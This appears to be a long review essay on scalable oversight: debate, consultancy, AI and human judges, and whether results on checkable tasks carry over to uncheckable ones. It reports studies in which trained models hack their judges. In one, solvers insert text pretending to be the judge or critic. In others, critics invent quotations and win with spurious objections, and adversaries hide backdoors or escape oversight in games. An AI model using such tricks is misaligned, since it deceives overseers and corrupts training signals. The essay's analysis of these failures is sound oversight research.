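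They also expect expert answers to become harder to collect as AI improves, and suggest that some subjects, such as moral reasoning, may already lack a good way to collect them. An outcome-grounded reward can bring non-experts closer to the experts' judgment, but its labels are only as good as the experts' answers. On questions that the experts can't answer, a trainer would have to rely on judges' verdicts and use a procedure that makes false arguments harder to believe than true ones.

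## Does hearing two sides give a better reward than hearing one?

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way of training AI systems. It is the best-known procedure meant to make false arguments harder to believe than true ones. Two AIs argue against each other in front of a judge, and the one the judge believes gets the reward, so the trainer doesn't need a label for the right answer.

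The proposal assumes that it is easier to expose a false claim than to defend one. In the lease example, 80 of 100 readers believed the wrong explanation and 60 believed the right one. Suppose a second AI replies to each. It can show that the rule cited in the wrong explanation applies only to commercial leases, and the number who believe that explanation falls to 30. Against the right explanation it can only object that the exception is awkward, and the number falls to 50. The rewards for being believed are then 0.3 and 0.5, so training favours the right explanation, although nobody told the trainer what the law is. The readers didn't have to know housing law either, because they only had to check whether the lease was commercial.

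This works only if the reply persuades at least 20 more people to stop believing the wrong explanation than the right one. If a clever rival could talk 30 people out of either explanation, the wrong one would still get the higher reward, 0.5 against 0.3. We would need experiments to find out whether real debates produce a large enough difference, and the answer may change once training has made the AIs better at winning.

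### What to compare a debate with

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also includes a baseline in which the judge answers without any argument.

The result depends a lot on who picks the consultant's side. Suppose an AI knows the right answer 80% of the time, and the judge believes whatever it hears. In assigned consultancy, where the experimenter picks the side by tossing a coin, the judge will be right 50% of the time. In open consultancy, where the AI chooses its own side, the judge will be right 80% of the time. A debate that brought the judge to 70% would beat assigned consultancy but lose to open consultancy. Open consultancy is also closer to ordinary use, since developers don't normally make a chatbot defend an answer it thinks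 is wrong.

### People as judges

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment in which the debaters had a text that the judges couldn't see. Debate beat consultancy when the debaters were skilled people. The judges said that a lone human consultant was much harder to judge because they couldn't tell whether the consultant was lying. But the judges began with no strong opinion on the questions, whereas real supervisors often have one, which may be wrong.

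Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied judges who already had beliefs about the topic. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). For each, they wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. They recruited people so that about half began with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a mistaken one. Each person picked a statement, read an exchange, and picked again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the statements in three turns of up to 100 words.

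The study collected 507 human judgments, but it spread them over five conditions. These three tested individual judges:

| What people read | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate about the same question | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One AI arguing for an assigned answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate about a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |

Only the gain in the top row is statistically significant (*p* = 0.028). The percentages imply that about 92 people were in that group, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. That is encouraging, because more people switched to the right answer than away from it. But the group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, and people who were partly guessing would tend to drift back towards 50% on a second try. The final 57.6% is also only about 9 points above the consultancy group's 48.8%, and with groups this small the standard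 error of that difference is between 7 and 8 points. The consultants had to argue for the false statement half the time, so open consultancy might have done better.

Carro and colleagues read the third row as a sign that the benefit of a debate carries over to related questions, because people in the two debate groups ended up about equally accurate. But the gain is not significant, and the difference between the two groups could plausibly be anything from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the data are compatible with the benefit carrying over fully or not at all.

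Verdicts that are right 57.6% of the time are a poor substitute for labels. If the errors were random, a trainer would need about 43 times as many verdicts as perfect labels to tell two answers apart, by the same arithmetic as for any wrong labels. But a judge's errors are unlikely to be random. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, prove that on some problems a few mistakes by the judge cause several times as many mistakes in what the debaters learn.

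Selecting confident verdicts or combining several people's verdicts can improve accuracy. When Carro and colleagues pooled the judges who had read a debate on their own question, 61.3% were right, compared with 75.0% of the roughly one quarter who gave a confidence of 85 or more out of 100. When several people's verdicts were combined, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate brought no further gain. But a trainer who used only confident verdicts would be rewarding AIs for making people confident.

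### Weaker AI models as judges

Training needs far more verdicts than people can supply, so the judge is usually another AI model. Carro and colleagues had several models judge the same debates and got mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop may be due to chance. Google's small open model Gemma 3 fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, a drop that chance does not explain. When the researchers instructed models to hold a mistaken belief about the topic, debate corrected some of them and pushed others further into the mistake.

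A trainer cares more about how accurate the final verdicts are than about the contrast in the paper's title, between people who improve and models that don't. The commercial models that hadn't been given a belief were right 79% to 96% of the time after a debate, far more often than the people. These models probably knew most of the facts already, so a debate could add little. We therefore learn little from the experiment about judges who don't already know the facts.

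*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with open consultancy on harder tasks: 976 programming problems and 120 abstract logic puzzles. In both setups, a stronger model, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it. Debate added a critic, a second copy of the stronger model that could agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct, and the researchers checked its verdict against tests or the known answer.

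They scored the verdicts with macro-F1, which averages a judge's performance on correct and on incorrect solutions, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly. They also reviewed the judges' written reasoning to see how often a judge that reached the right verdict had worked through the problem itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge did its own checking: consultancy | Judge did its own checking: debate |
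|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

(With a simpler prompt, the gain in the top row was 7.3 points.)

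Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues point out that five pairings are few. Each pairing also met either both conditions or neither, so nobody can tell from these data whether one condition would be enough.

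In the three successful pairings, debate lowered the judge's acceptance rate for incorrect solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed its rejection rate for correct ones. Accepting fewer incorrect solutions is the more useful improvement for training, since rewarding a wrong solution teaches the model to produce more like it. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second consultant didn't close the gap, so the benefit doesn't come just from using more computing power.

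Nearly all of the effect came from a single critique. Judges who saw only the opening statements agreed with judges who saw the full debate, including rebuttals, on 94% to 99% of verdicts. In the successful pairings, the judge's score came within 3 points of the critic's, so the judge was in effect adopting the critic's opinion. The critic's role looks more like that of a second reviewer than a debate opponent, since it was free to agree and nobody had trained it to win. If a trainer rewards the critic for defeating the proposer, objecting to a correct solution is rewarded just as much as objecting to a wrong one.

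### What happens to a judge under training

A judge that is fairly accurate on ordinary answers can become much less accurate once a model trains against it. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that judges without a reference answer are inherently prone to this problem because their score measures how plausible an answer looks.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen models on school maths problems, with rewards from an AI judge that saw the problem and the solution. With a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, the share of the smaller model's answers that the judge accepted rose from 68% to nearly 100%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 9%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the share accepted rose only from 47% to 58%, and accuracy stayed at 33%. In one wrong answer that this judge accepted, the model correctly worked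 out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added them up to 31 instead of 41.

The larger of the two models did improve, by about 5 points, when Wang based its reward on the true answers instead. Wang also found that the judge's accuracy predicted how badly a model could fool it, while the gap in ability between the model and the judge did not clearly do so. However, 12 combinations of models were too few to separate the two explanations.

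### Training with a critic

Kenton and a team at Google DeepMind tested whether a critic can protect the judge. Debate training itself wasn't new. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, had trained models to argue about reading-comprehension questions, but they assigned the sides, so half the time a debater had to defend a wrong answer. In Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the model writes its own solution. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which works like RLHF with an AI model in place of the human raters.)

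The tasks were competition maths problems. The model in training was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed and which could solve about two-thirds of the problems on its own. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it. This setup imitates a future in which people or older models supervise newer ones.

One model acted as both solver and critic. It wrote a solution, then read it and wrote a critique. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether the solver's final answer was correct. If six votes were in favour, for example, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25. The comparison model trained only as a solver, and the judge read only its solution. A third version took its reward from the true answers instead of the judge, to show roughly how well training could go. In the other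 two versions, the researchers used the true answers only for measurement.

Without a critic, the solver learned to manipulate the judge by inserting comments into its solutions in which it pretended to be the judge or the critic. About 90% of solutions did this when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. When training included a critic, the solver did not develop these tricks, the judge's verdicts kept matching the truth about equally well for much longer, and accuracy rose to a plateau.

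| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, solution only | 72.6% |
| Judge, solution and critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the true answers. This 2-point gain is probably real, but the evidence is weaker than the reported 99.87% probability suggests because, as the researchers acknowledge, the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The figure for true answers comes from a single run.

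### Why keeping the peak matters

The table understates the difference, because only somebody with the answers can find the stage where accuracy peaks. Kenton and colleagues could do so by plotting accuracy at every stage. A trainer who has no labels sees only the reward, and without a critic the reward keeps rising after accuracy has started to fall. That trainer would mistake the rising reward for progress, keep training, and end up with a worse model than the one from an earlier stage. Stopping early as a precaution doesn't solve the problem, because the trainer can't tell whether accuracy is still rising.

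With a critic, accuracy levelled off instead of falling, so a trainer could stop at almost any late point and get a model close to the best one. This stability would matter more than 2 points of peak accuracy on any task where labels are missing.

Part of the stability may come from slower learning, however. To keep the two roles in balance, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. A model that learns more slowly also takes longer to find ways to fool a judge. But the debate runs reached a higher peak, and the solver seemed to stop improving after about 40% of the training, which is evidence against this explanation. A solver trained alone at the same reduced pace would be a better comparison.

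The critic also has to learn along with the solver. In preliminary runs, a ready-made critic that didn't change during training did no better than no critic. Elasky and colleagues found an untrained critic useful for judging solutions, but their proposer wasn't learning to get past it.

Whether it helps to let the solver reply to the critique depends on the judge. Kenton and colleagues weakened theirs by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words, so it probably couldn't solve the problems itself. The solver then fooled the judge sooner. Letting the solver reply delayed this and brought accuracy close to what the stronger judge had achieved with a single critique. With the stronger judge, the reply made no difference, as in Elasky and colleagues' tests.

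### A critic that wins too often

Debate training worked only after the researchers limited the length of the critiques. In early runs without this limit, the critiques grew much longer, the judge favoured long critiques, and the critic won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, two members of the team, write in a post with the same title as the paper that accuracy then collapsed. If the judge rejects nearly every solution, right and wrong solutions both earn close to 0, so the reward barely distinguishes them.

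Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty for going over, restored the balance, but the critic was still not honest. It still used bold type and capital letters and objected to ambiguities in the wording of the problems. With the weakened judge, it often invented quotations from the solution. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions but rewarded for getting them rejected, and by late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct.

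Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't regard a dishonest critic as a failure in itself, because a developer would keep only the solver's first answer and discard the critiques. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the truth. This view makes sense if the aim is a model that solves problems well. It is less helpful if the aim is explanations that help people decide, because the critiques are the part of the debate that addresses the judge's doubts, and training made them less trustworthy.

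The limits also have a drawback, because a subtle mistake may take more than 150 words to explain. A trainer could see without any labels that the critic was winning too often, but Kenton and colleagues measured accuracy to confirm that their limits worked, and that check requires known answers. They expect debate training to teach the players to fool the judge unless something restrains them.

In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), as Kenton and colleagues describe it, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge's verdicts got worse. The solver can improve even while the judge gets worse. Suppose the critic has become so persuasive that the judge accepts only 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. The judge is now mistaken about most correct solutions, but a correct solution still earns more than a wrong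 one on average, so the solver keeps improving as long as some difference remains.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the studies to how capable the model was at the start. The model that Wells and colleagues used had nearly mastered its maths problems, so they had to handicap it by shortening its reasoning. That explanation may be right, but the studies also used different models, problems and training methods, and neither isolates the cause. Both studies found that the solver can improve under debate and that the critic will try to fool the judge.

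### Rewarding critiques with true labels

Kenton and colleagues also ran a small test that comes closer to an outcome-grounded reward than any of this. They froze the solver and trained only the critic, in two ways, both using the true answers. In one, the critic earned its reward for correctly saying whether a solution was right. In the other, it earned its reward when the judge reached the right verdict after reading the critique.

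The second version has the same structure as HD-RL, with the critique as the explanation and the judge as the recipient. The label changes what the critic has to learn. Suppose that, after reading the critique, six of the judge's eight votes are that the solution is correct:

| The solution is in fact | Critic's reward in a debate | Critic's reward based on the label |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.25 | 0.25 |
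| Correct | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The two rewards are the same when the solution is wrong and opposite when it is correct. In that case, only the reward that uses the label encourages the critic to call the solution correct.

The critic learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones with reasonable accuracy, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on the judge's verdict. The HD-RL experiment had also shown that knowing the answer and getting a reader to reach it are different skills.

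This result is worth taking seriously, but it isn't strong enough to rely on. The researchers describe the test briefly, did not study the critiques it produced, and warn that the two rewards can't be compared directly with each other or with those in the main experiments. They suggest that progress may have been slow because the judge's votes are too noisy to learn from, or because the judge rarely changes its first assessment.

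Noise would be a serious obstacle. If the judge is equally likely to vote either way, the average of eight votes has a standard deviation of about 0.18. A critique that raised the chance of a correct vote from 50% to 60% would often score lower than one that had no effect. HD-RL avoided this because its simulator returned a probability for each set of hints instead of a few votes.

A judge that seldom changes its mind would be a harder problem than noise. If it votes the same way whatever the critic writes, every critique of a given solution earns the same reward, so the critic can't learn which critiques are better. The volunteers in HD-RL had little idea who had written a post and were easy to persuade, whereas a judge that can solve two-thirds of the problems alone has its own views, as do most doctors and lawyers. Fitting a simulator to the judge's recorded votes would help separate the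 two problems. If the critic learned quickly when trained with the simulator, noise was the main obstacle.

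## Do results on checkable tasks carry over to tasks nobody can check?

Each maths problem that Kenton and colleagues used had an answer key, so they could show that a critic made training more stable. They used these problems to imitate tasks that have no key, such as open-ended research. Most of the evidence on explanations and debate is similar. Researchers find that an explanation or a procedure raised accuracy on cases with known answers, then infer that it would do so where nobody knows the answer.

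Data from the checkable cases can't confirm that the results carry over to the others. Suppose readers judge 100 cases, of which experts can check 60. Explanations raise the number of correct decisions among those 60 from 30 to 39. Without explanations, readers would get 20 of the other 40 right. With explanations, they might get anywhere from none to all 40 right, so the overall effect could be anything from 11 fewer correct decisions to 29 more. The gain of nine is evidence about the other 40 only if the two groups are alike in the ways that affect whether explanations help.

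### What has to stay the same

An explanation helps by correcting a particular kind of mistake, so results carry over only if readers make the same kinds of mistakes on the tasks nobody can check. Suppose an AI learns to explain chest scans from patients who had a biopsy. If doctors tended to overlook small tumours in those patients, the highest rewards would go to explanations that direct attention to faint shadows. In patients who never had a biopsy, the more common mistake may be to see a tumour in harmless scar tissue. The same explanations would then make doctors less accurate, and no test result would show it.

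The AI also needs the same incentives on both kinds of task. For example, a model might lose reward for misleading reviews of programs in which testers have planted bugs. On programs nobody can check, its reward might depend on whether engineers accept the review. If it can recognise the testers' programs, it can learn to review those honestly and write whatever engineers will accept about the rest, and its score on the planted bugs would stay high.

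Finally, an explanation needs evidence to cite. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiments, the only help that clearly raised accuracy was search results and quotations, which people could weigh for themselves. An explanation of how a new drug will affect patients after 20 years can't quote a 20-year study. It can offer only reasoning and a conclusion, which together misled many people in the same experiments when the AI was wrong.

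Choosing cases because they have answers can break several of these conditions at once, as when the medical trials included only cases with a single accepted diagnosis. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) discusses this problem for AI safety research. A developer might train a model to predict experimental results, which is easy to score, and hope it also learns to predict whether an AI will scheme against its developers once deployed. The paper points out that the model has to keep performing well on both tasks when it moves from training to real use.

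### From easy questions to hard ones

Researchers have tested a related inference by training models on easy questions and then giving them hard ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, used questions that ranged from third-grade science to college physics, and models that are now old. They measured how much of the benefit of hard training questions a model could get from easy ones:

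(accuracy after easy training − accuracy without training) / (accuracy after hard training − accuracy without training)

with all three accuracies measured on hard questions. If a model scores 50% untrained, 60% after hard training and 58% after easy training, the result is 80%. The actual figures were usually between 70% and 100%. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has. Easy questions can even be the better choice, because experts label hard ones slowly and make more mistakes. The benefit may decline, however, when the hard questions are much harder than the training questions.

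In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) transferred a grader, rather than a problem-solver, from easy problems to hard ones. They trained a reward model on competition maths problems of difficulty levels 1 to 3, then used it to score solutions to level 4 and 5 problems without training on answers to those problems. They reasoned that judging a solution is easier than producing one, so the skill of judging should carry over further. A small model trained against this grader did better than models trained on answers from all five levels. A trainer could try the same with explanations by fitting a grader to cases where readers' decisions can be scored, then using it on cases where they can't.

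Later work is less encouraging. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured difficulty by how thousands of language models had done on each question. In their formula, the chance that a model answers correctly is

1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

so a model whose ability equals a question's difficulty gets it right half the time, and one that is a point above it gets it right 73% of the time. They sorted each of six sets of questions into ten groups by difficulty, trained models on one group and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring groups. Across larger gaps it helped less, and sometimes it left models worse than they had been untrained.

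Kordi and colleagues also found that the questions people consider hard are often not the ones that are hard for models. Longer answers were associated with greater difficulty for models in one set of maths problems (a correlation of 0.56) but with less difficulty in a set of professional exam questions (−0.28). Someone who sorts cases by human difficulty may therefore underestimate how much harder the questions become for a model.

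*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found that models trained on hard problems could also solve easy ones, but models trained on easy problems didn't improve on hard ones. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that training on short planning problems helped with longer ones of the same kind, but had almost no effect or hurt performance when the same procedure was presented in a different form.

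Uncheckable tasks usually differ from checkable ones in kind as well as difficulty. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared training on maths and code, where a program can verify the answer, with training on open-ended requests. Rewards from a reward model, which predicts people's preferences, improved models on both kinds of task. Rewards from a verifier improved open-ended answers only up to a point, whatever questions the researchers used. Open-ended requests have no answer key, so the researchers had to rely on AI judges to measure the quality of the answers.

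### Persuasion may carry over better than accuracy

These studies score models' answers. None tests whether explanations that a model learned to write on easy cases help people with hard ones, and no published study seems to have done so. Carro and colleagues' test of whether a debate helps people with a related question comes closest, but its result was inconclusive. Elasky and colleagues hypothesize that their findings on code and logic extend to tasks without a checker.

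Adding a reader creates a risk that doesn't arise when a model only answers questions, because the model's ability to persuade can carry over to hard cases even when its knowledge doesn't. Suppose that, after training, 80% of readers adopt whatever conclusion an explanation supports, on easy and hard cases alike, and the rest answer as they would alone. On easy cases the model is right 90% of the time and readers alone are right 60% of the time. With the explanations, readers are right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 84% of the time, 24 points higher than alone. On hard cases the model is right 50% of the time and readers alone are right 55% of the time. With the explanations, readers are right 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 51% of the time, 4 points lower than alone.

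An experiment could look for this using only checkable cases. For example, Shu and colleagues could train their hint-writing model on posts from one AI model and test it on posts from a newer model whose writing is harder to recognise. They would need to report readers' accuracy separately for posts the hint-writing model got right and posts it got wrong.

### When the AI outgrows its judge

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as the overseen model becomes more capable than the overseer. They used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent has about a 91% chance of winning. Each model had a general rating, taken from a public leaderboard of chatbots, and separate ratings for how well it played the overseer and the adversary in four games. From these, they estimated how often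 the overseer would succeed against a model whose general rating was 400 points higher.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out in discussion which player is secretly the killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice hidden behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

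Debate looks best, but its judge can succeed 50% of the time by picking at random, while an overseer playing the other games at random almost never wins. If a judge is right 51.7% of the time and errs at random, a trainer would need almost 900 times as many verdicts as perfect labels to tell two answers apart.

The trend in debate was more encouraging than the rate. On one set of questions, more capable models were better judges but no better at winning as debaters. On another, ability made little difference in either role. In Backdoor Code, adversaries gained more from general ability than overseers did. More capable adversaries more often wrote a backdoor that worked, but they were no better at hiding a working one.

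The estimates allow for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Whether stages help depends on how much the game favors the overseer. If the overseer's role gives it a 400-point advantage, overseeing a model 400 points stronger in one step succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 0.76 × 0.76 ≈ 58% of the time. If neither role has an advantage, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps succeed 6% of the time.

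Engels and colleagues used models that are now old, told them to behave badly instead of training them to, and fitted straight lines to the ratings. A 400-point rating gap may also be the wrong thing to measure. In Wang's training experiments, one judge had a larger lead over the model it judged than another judge did, but its model fooled it 3.5 times sooner. The judge that was fooled sooner was the less accurate of the two. Nearly all of Wang's judges were at least as large as the models they judged, so the experiments provide little evidence about judges that are clearly weaker than the models they judge.

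### A flaw that neither side can find

Debate depends on the honest side being able to show where a false argument goes wrong. In 2020 Beth Barnes described arguments where the honest side can't do this, a difficulty now known as the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses prime numbers to explain the problem.

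If both debaters are given a 600-digit number that is the product of two secret primes, the Miller–Rabin test can quickly convince them that it isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors. No published method lets an ordinary computer find them in a reasonable time.

The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, splits its possible divisors into ten ranges and says that none of them contains an actual divisor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which, so picks a range at random. The dishonest debater splits that range into ten, and the two continue this way until a single candidate is left. The judge tries it, correctly finds that it doesn't divide the number, and awards the debate to the dishonest debater.

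In this example the honest debater could show the judge the Miller–Rabin test, but other arguments have no such shortcut. Someone arguing that a huge program has no backdoor could divide it into a thousand modules and declare each one harmless. A critic might have good reason for doubt, perhaps because the supplier's earlier programs usually had backdoors, but that doesn't show which module to inspect.

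According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the problem arose without prompting in earlier experiments on debate. It may limit how far results carry over. Critics in Kenton and colleagues' study had to describe a mistake in a competition problem in at most 150 words, and such mistakes are usually small enough to find and describe. An answer to a harder task may contain flaws that no critic can locate, and without an answer key the judge's verdicts would look just as reasonable.

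### Doubting an argument without finding its flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a debate in which the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, splits a claim into parts. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each part is true. The prover then picks a part and says whether its estimate is too high or too low, and the two repeat the process on that part until they reach a claim a person can judge. If the prover named the right direction, its reward grows with the size of the estimate's error.

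Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator can give each part a 90% chance of being true and the ten together no chance of all being true. The prover picks a part, probably a true one, and objects that 90% is too low. If the part is true, the prover is right, but the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover then splits that part into ten to hide a flaw in the same way, the estimator gives each new part 99%, and the error is one point. Hiding the flaw therefore earns the prover almost nothing.

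An honest prover is sure of winning only if it knows the answer to every part of the argument and the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts can't change the conclusion much. If two-thirds of published studies find that a drug works, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. But if the case for the drug depends on a chain of 99 steps that must all be correct, one mistake is enough to undermine it. The protocol rejects such a chain even when it is sound, because a false chain with a hidden flaw would look the same.

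The mathematical guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, not for each one. The bound on the estimator's work includes the factor *q* × 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of parts at each step. This factor is 128 for two parts and more than 10 billion for ten, so the ten-way split above is only an illustration. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong, and the July 2026 version corrects it by defining stability differently.

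*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler procedure whose guarantee holds for every question. One AI defends a claim by splitting it into parts and saying which are true. A challenger can win immediately by showing that the argument is too fragile. Otherwise, the challenger picks a part at random, using probabilities calculated from the argument's structure, and the process repeats.

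Suppose the claim is that most of 99 papers support a method, and the defender says 66 do. If the claim is false, the defender must have miscounted at least 17 of the 66, so checking one at random finds an error about a quarter of the time. If the defender says only 50 papers support the method, one miscounted paper could change the result, and the chance of finding it might be only 1 in 50. The defender then loses for relying on a fragile argument.

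With three levels of splitting, the chance of catching a false claim in one run is at least (1/4)³, or 1 in 64. About 190 runs, each ending with one human judgment, raise the overall chance of catching it to 95%. Checking every claim at the bottom level would take 99³ judgments, or almost a million. Li and colleagues prove that no procedure can do substantially better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers.

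### How much human judgment a debate needs

A debate can need far less human effort if the honest side can find the flaw. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits, or yes-or-no symbols, that a judge has to read. One AI writes out a calculation and the other points to a step that it says is wrong. In a calculation with a million steps, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which step is disputed and three more to check it. But this result assumes debaters of unlimited ability. When no debater can locate the mistake, the judge again needs something like Li and colleagues' 190 separate judgments.

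Those 190 judgments are enough only if people never get them wrong. Suppose they misjudge 5% of the final claims at random. Over 190 runs, an honest defender would seem to be wrong nine or ten times and a dishonest one about twelve times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It would take roughly a thousand runs to tell the two apart, and if the errors aren't random, more runs won't help.

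Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, looked for errors of this kind. They generated 68 debates about detective stories, in which one AI accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In all but four, they rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known weakness in human judgment. They planted an early impression in some and added fallacies, jargon or length to others. Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a culprit, with a bonus for choosing correctly.

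The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used it, whether that side was right or wrong. Estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was precise enough to establish an effect on its own. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the average effect of such rhetoric is probably smaller. But training also favours whatever sways the judge, and can select from many more versions.

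In Carro and colleagues' study, people were right 57.6% of the time after a debate. If only the dishonest side used these techniques and they had the same effect there, accuracy would fall to about 49%. Liu and colleagues could detect the shift because every story had a known culprit. On a question nobody can answer, nobody could tell which verdicts jargon had swayed.

### Proofs that a computer can check

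Mathematics is an exception, because a computer can confirm an argument that is too long for anyone to read. If someone writes a proof in Lean, a language made for this purpose, a program can check that each step follows from earlier ones. Reading a 17-million-line proof at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day, would take 16 years, but the program could still check every step.

Such proofs could supply labels for training explanations, although no published experiment seems to have tried it, so the rest of this argument is reasoning. A trainer could show readers two statements and ask which one is true, where *n* is any whole number from 0 up:

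- *n*² + *n* + 41 is always a prime number.
- *n*² + *n* + 41 is never divisible by a whole number from 2 to 40.

Both statements seem to hold when you try a few values. The formula gives a prime for every *n* from 0 to 39, but *n* = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Lean can confirm this counterexample and check a proof of the second statement. An AI would explain the choice in ordinary language and earn a reward when readers pick the second statement. The readers wouldn't need to know Lean.

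These labels would be almost free of error, and they could cover statements too hard for any expert to settle. They would allow a direct test of the inference, at least within mathematics. A trainer could reward explanations of textbook lemmas, which are small results used as steps in larger proofs, and then test readers on lemmas from a proof that no person has read. Lean would take the place of the experts in a sandwiching experiment.

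Lean checks a formal statement, though, which may not mean what readers think it means. Lean's subtraction on natural numbers gives 0 when the true result would be negative. The formal statement that *a* − *b* + *b* = *a* for all natural numbers is therefore false, since 3 − 5 + 5 comes out as 5. A reader who understood it as ordinary arithmetic would correctly call it true and lose the reward. Mathematicians can usually read the final statement of a long proof and confirm that it is the right one, but a lemma deep inside the proof may rest on long chains of definitions that nobody has examined.

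The label also shows only which statement is true, so an explanation could earn its reward by teaching readers a trick, such as distrusting any claim with "always" in it, or by giving false reasons for the right choice. If the trainer makes false statements by altering true ones, the AI may learn to recognise the alterations.

Success in mathematics might not extend to other fields either. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) rewarded a model whenever a program could prove that its code met a formal specification. The model's success at writing code rose from 17.2% to 36.6% on tasks that used a programming language and verifier it had never trained on. The skill carried over, but only to another task with a formal checker. Most legal and medical arguments have no such checker, and they depend on weighing uncertain evidence rather than on a chain of certain steps.

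### Three partial checks

A trainer who can't test explanations on the cases that matter can instead test them on the hardest cases with known answers, held out from training. This takes little extra work because the labels already exist. If explanations add 12 points of accuracy on the easiest third of cases, 8 on the middle third and 4 on the hardest, the trainer would be rash to expect a gain on even harder cases. Kordi and colleagues' results suggest sorting the cases by how often readers and models get them wrong, since people's impressions of difficulty can mislead. But testing on held-out cases can't show whether an AI behaves differently when it can tell that nobody will ever check its answer.

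Another option is to draw a random sample of the cases that normally go unchecked and put in as much work as needed to settle them, for example by having engineers examine a program for weeks. This comes closest to testing whether results carry over. If the AI can't predict which cases will be sampled, and the results affect its reward, it also has a reason to be honest about all of them.

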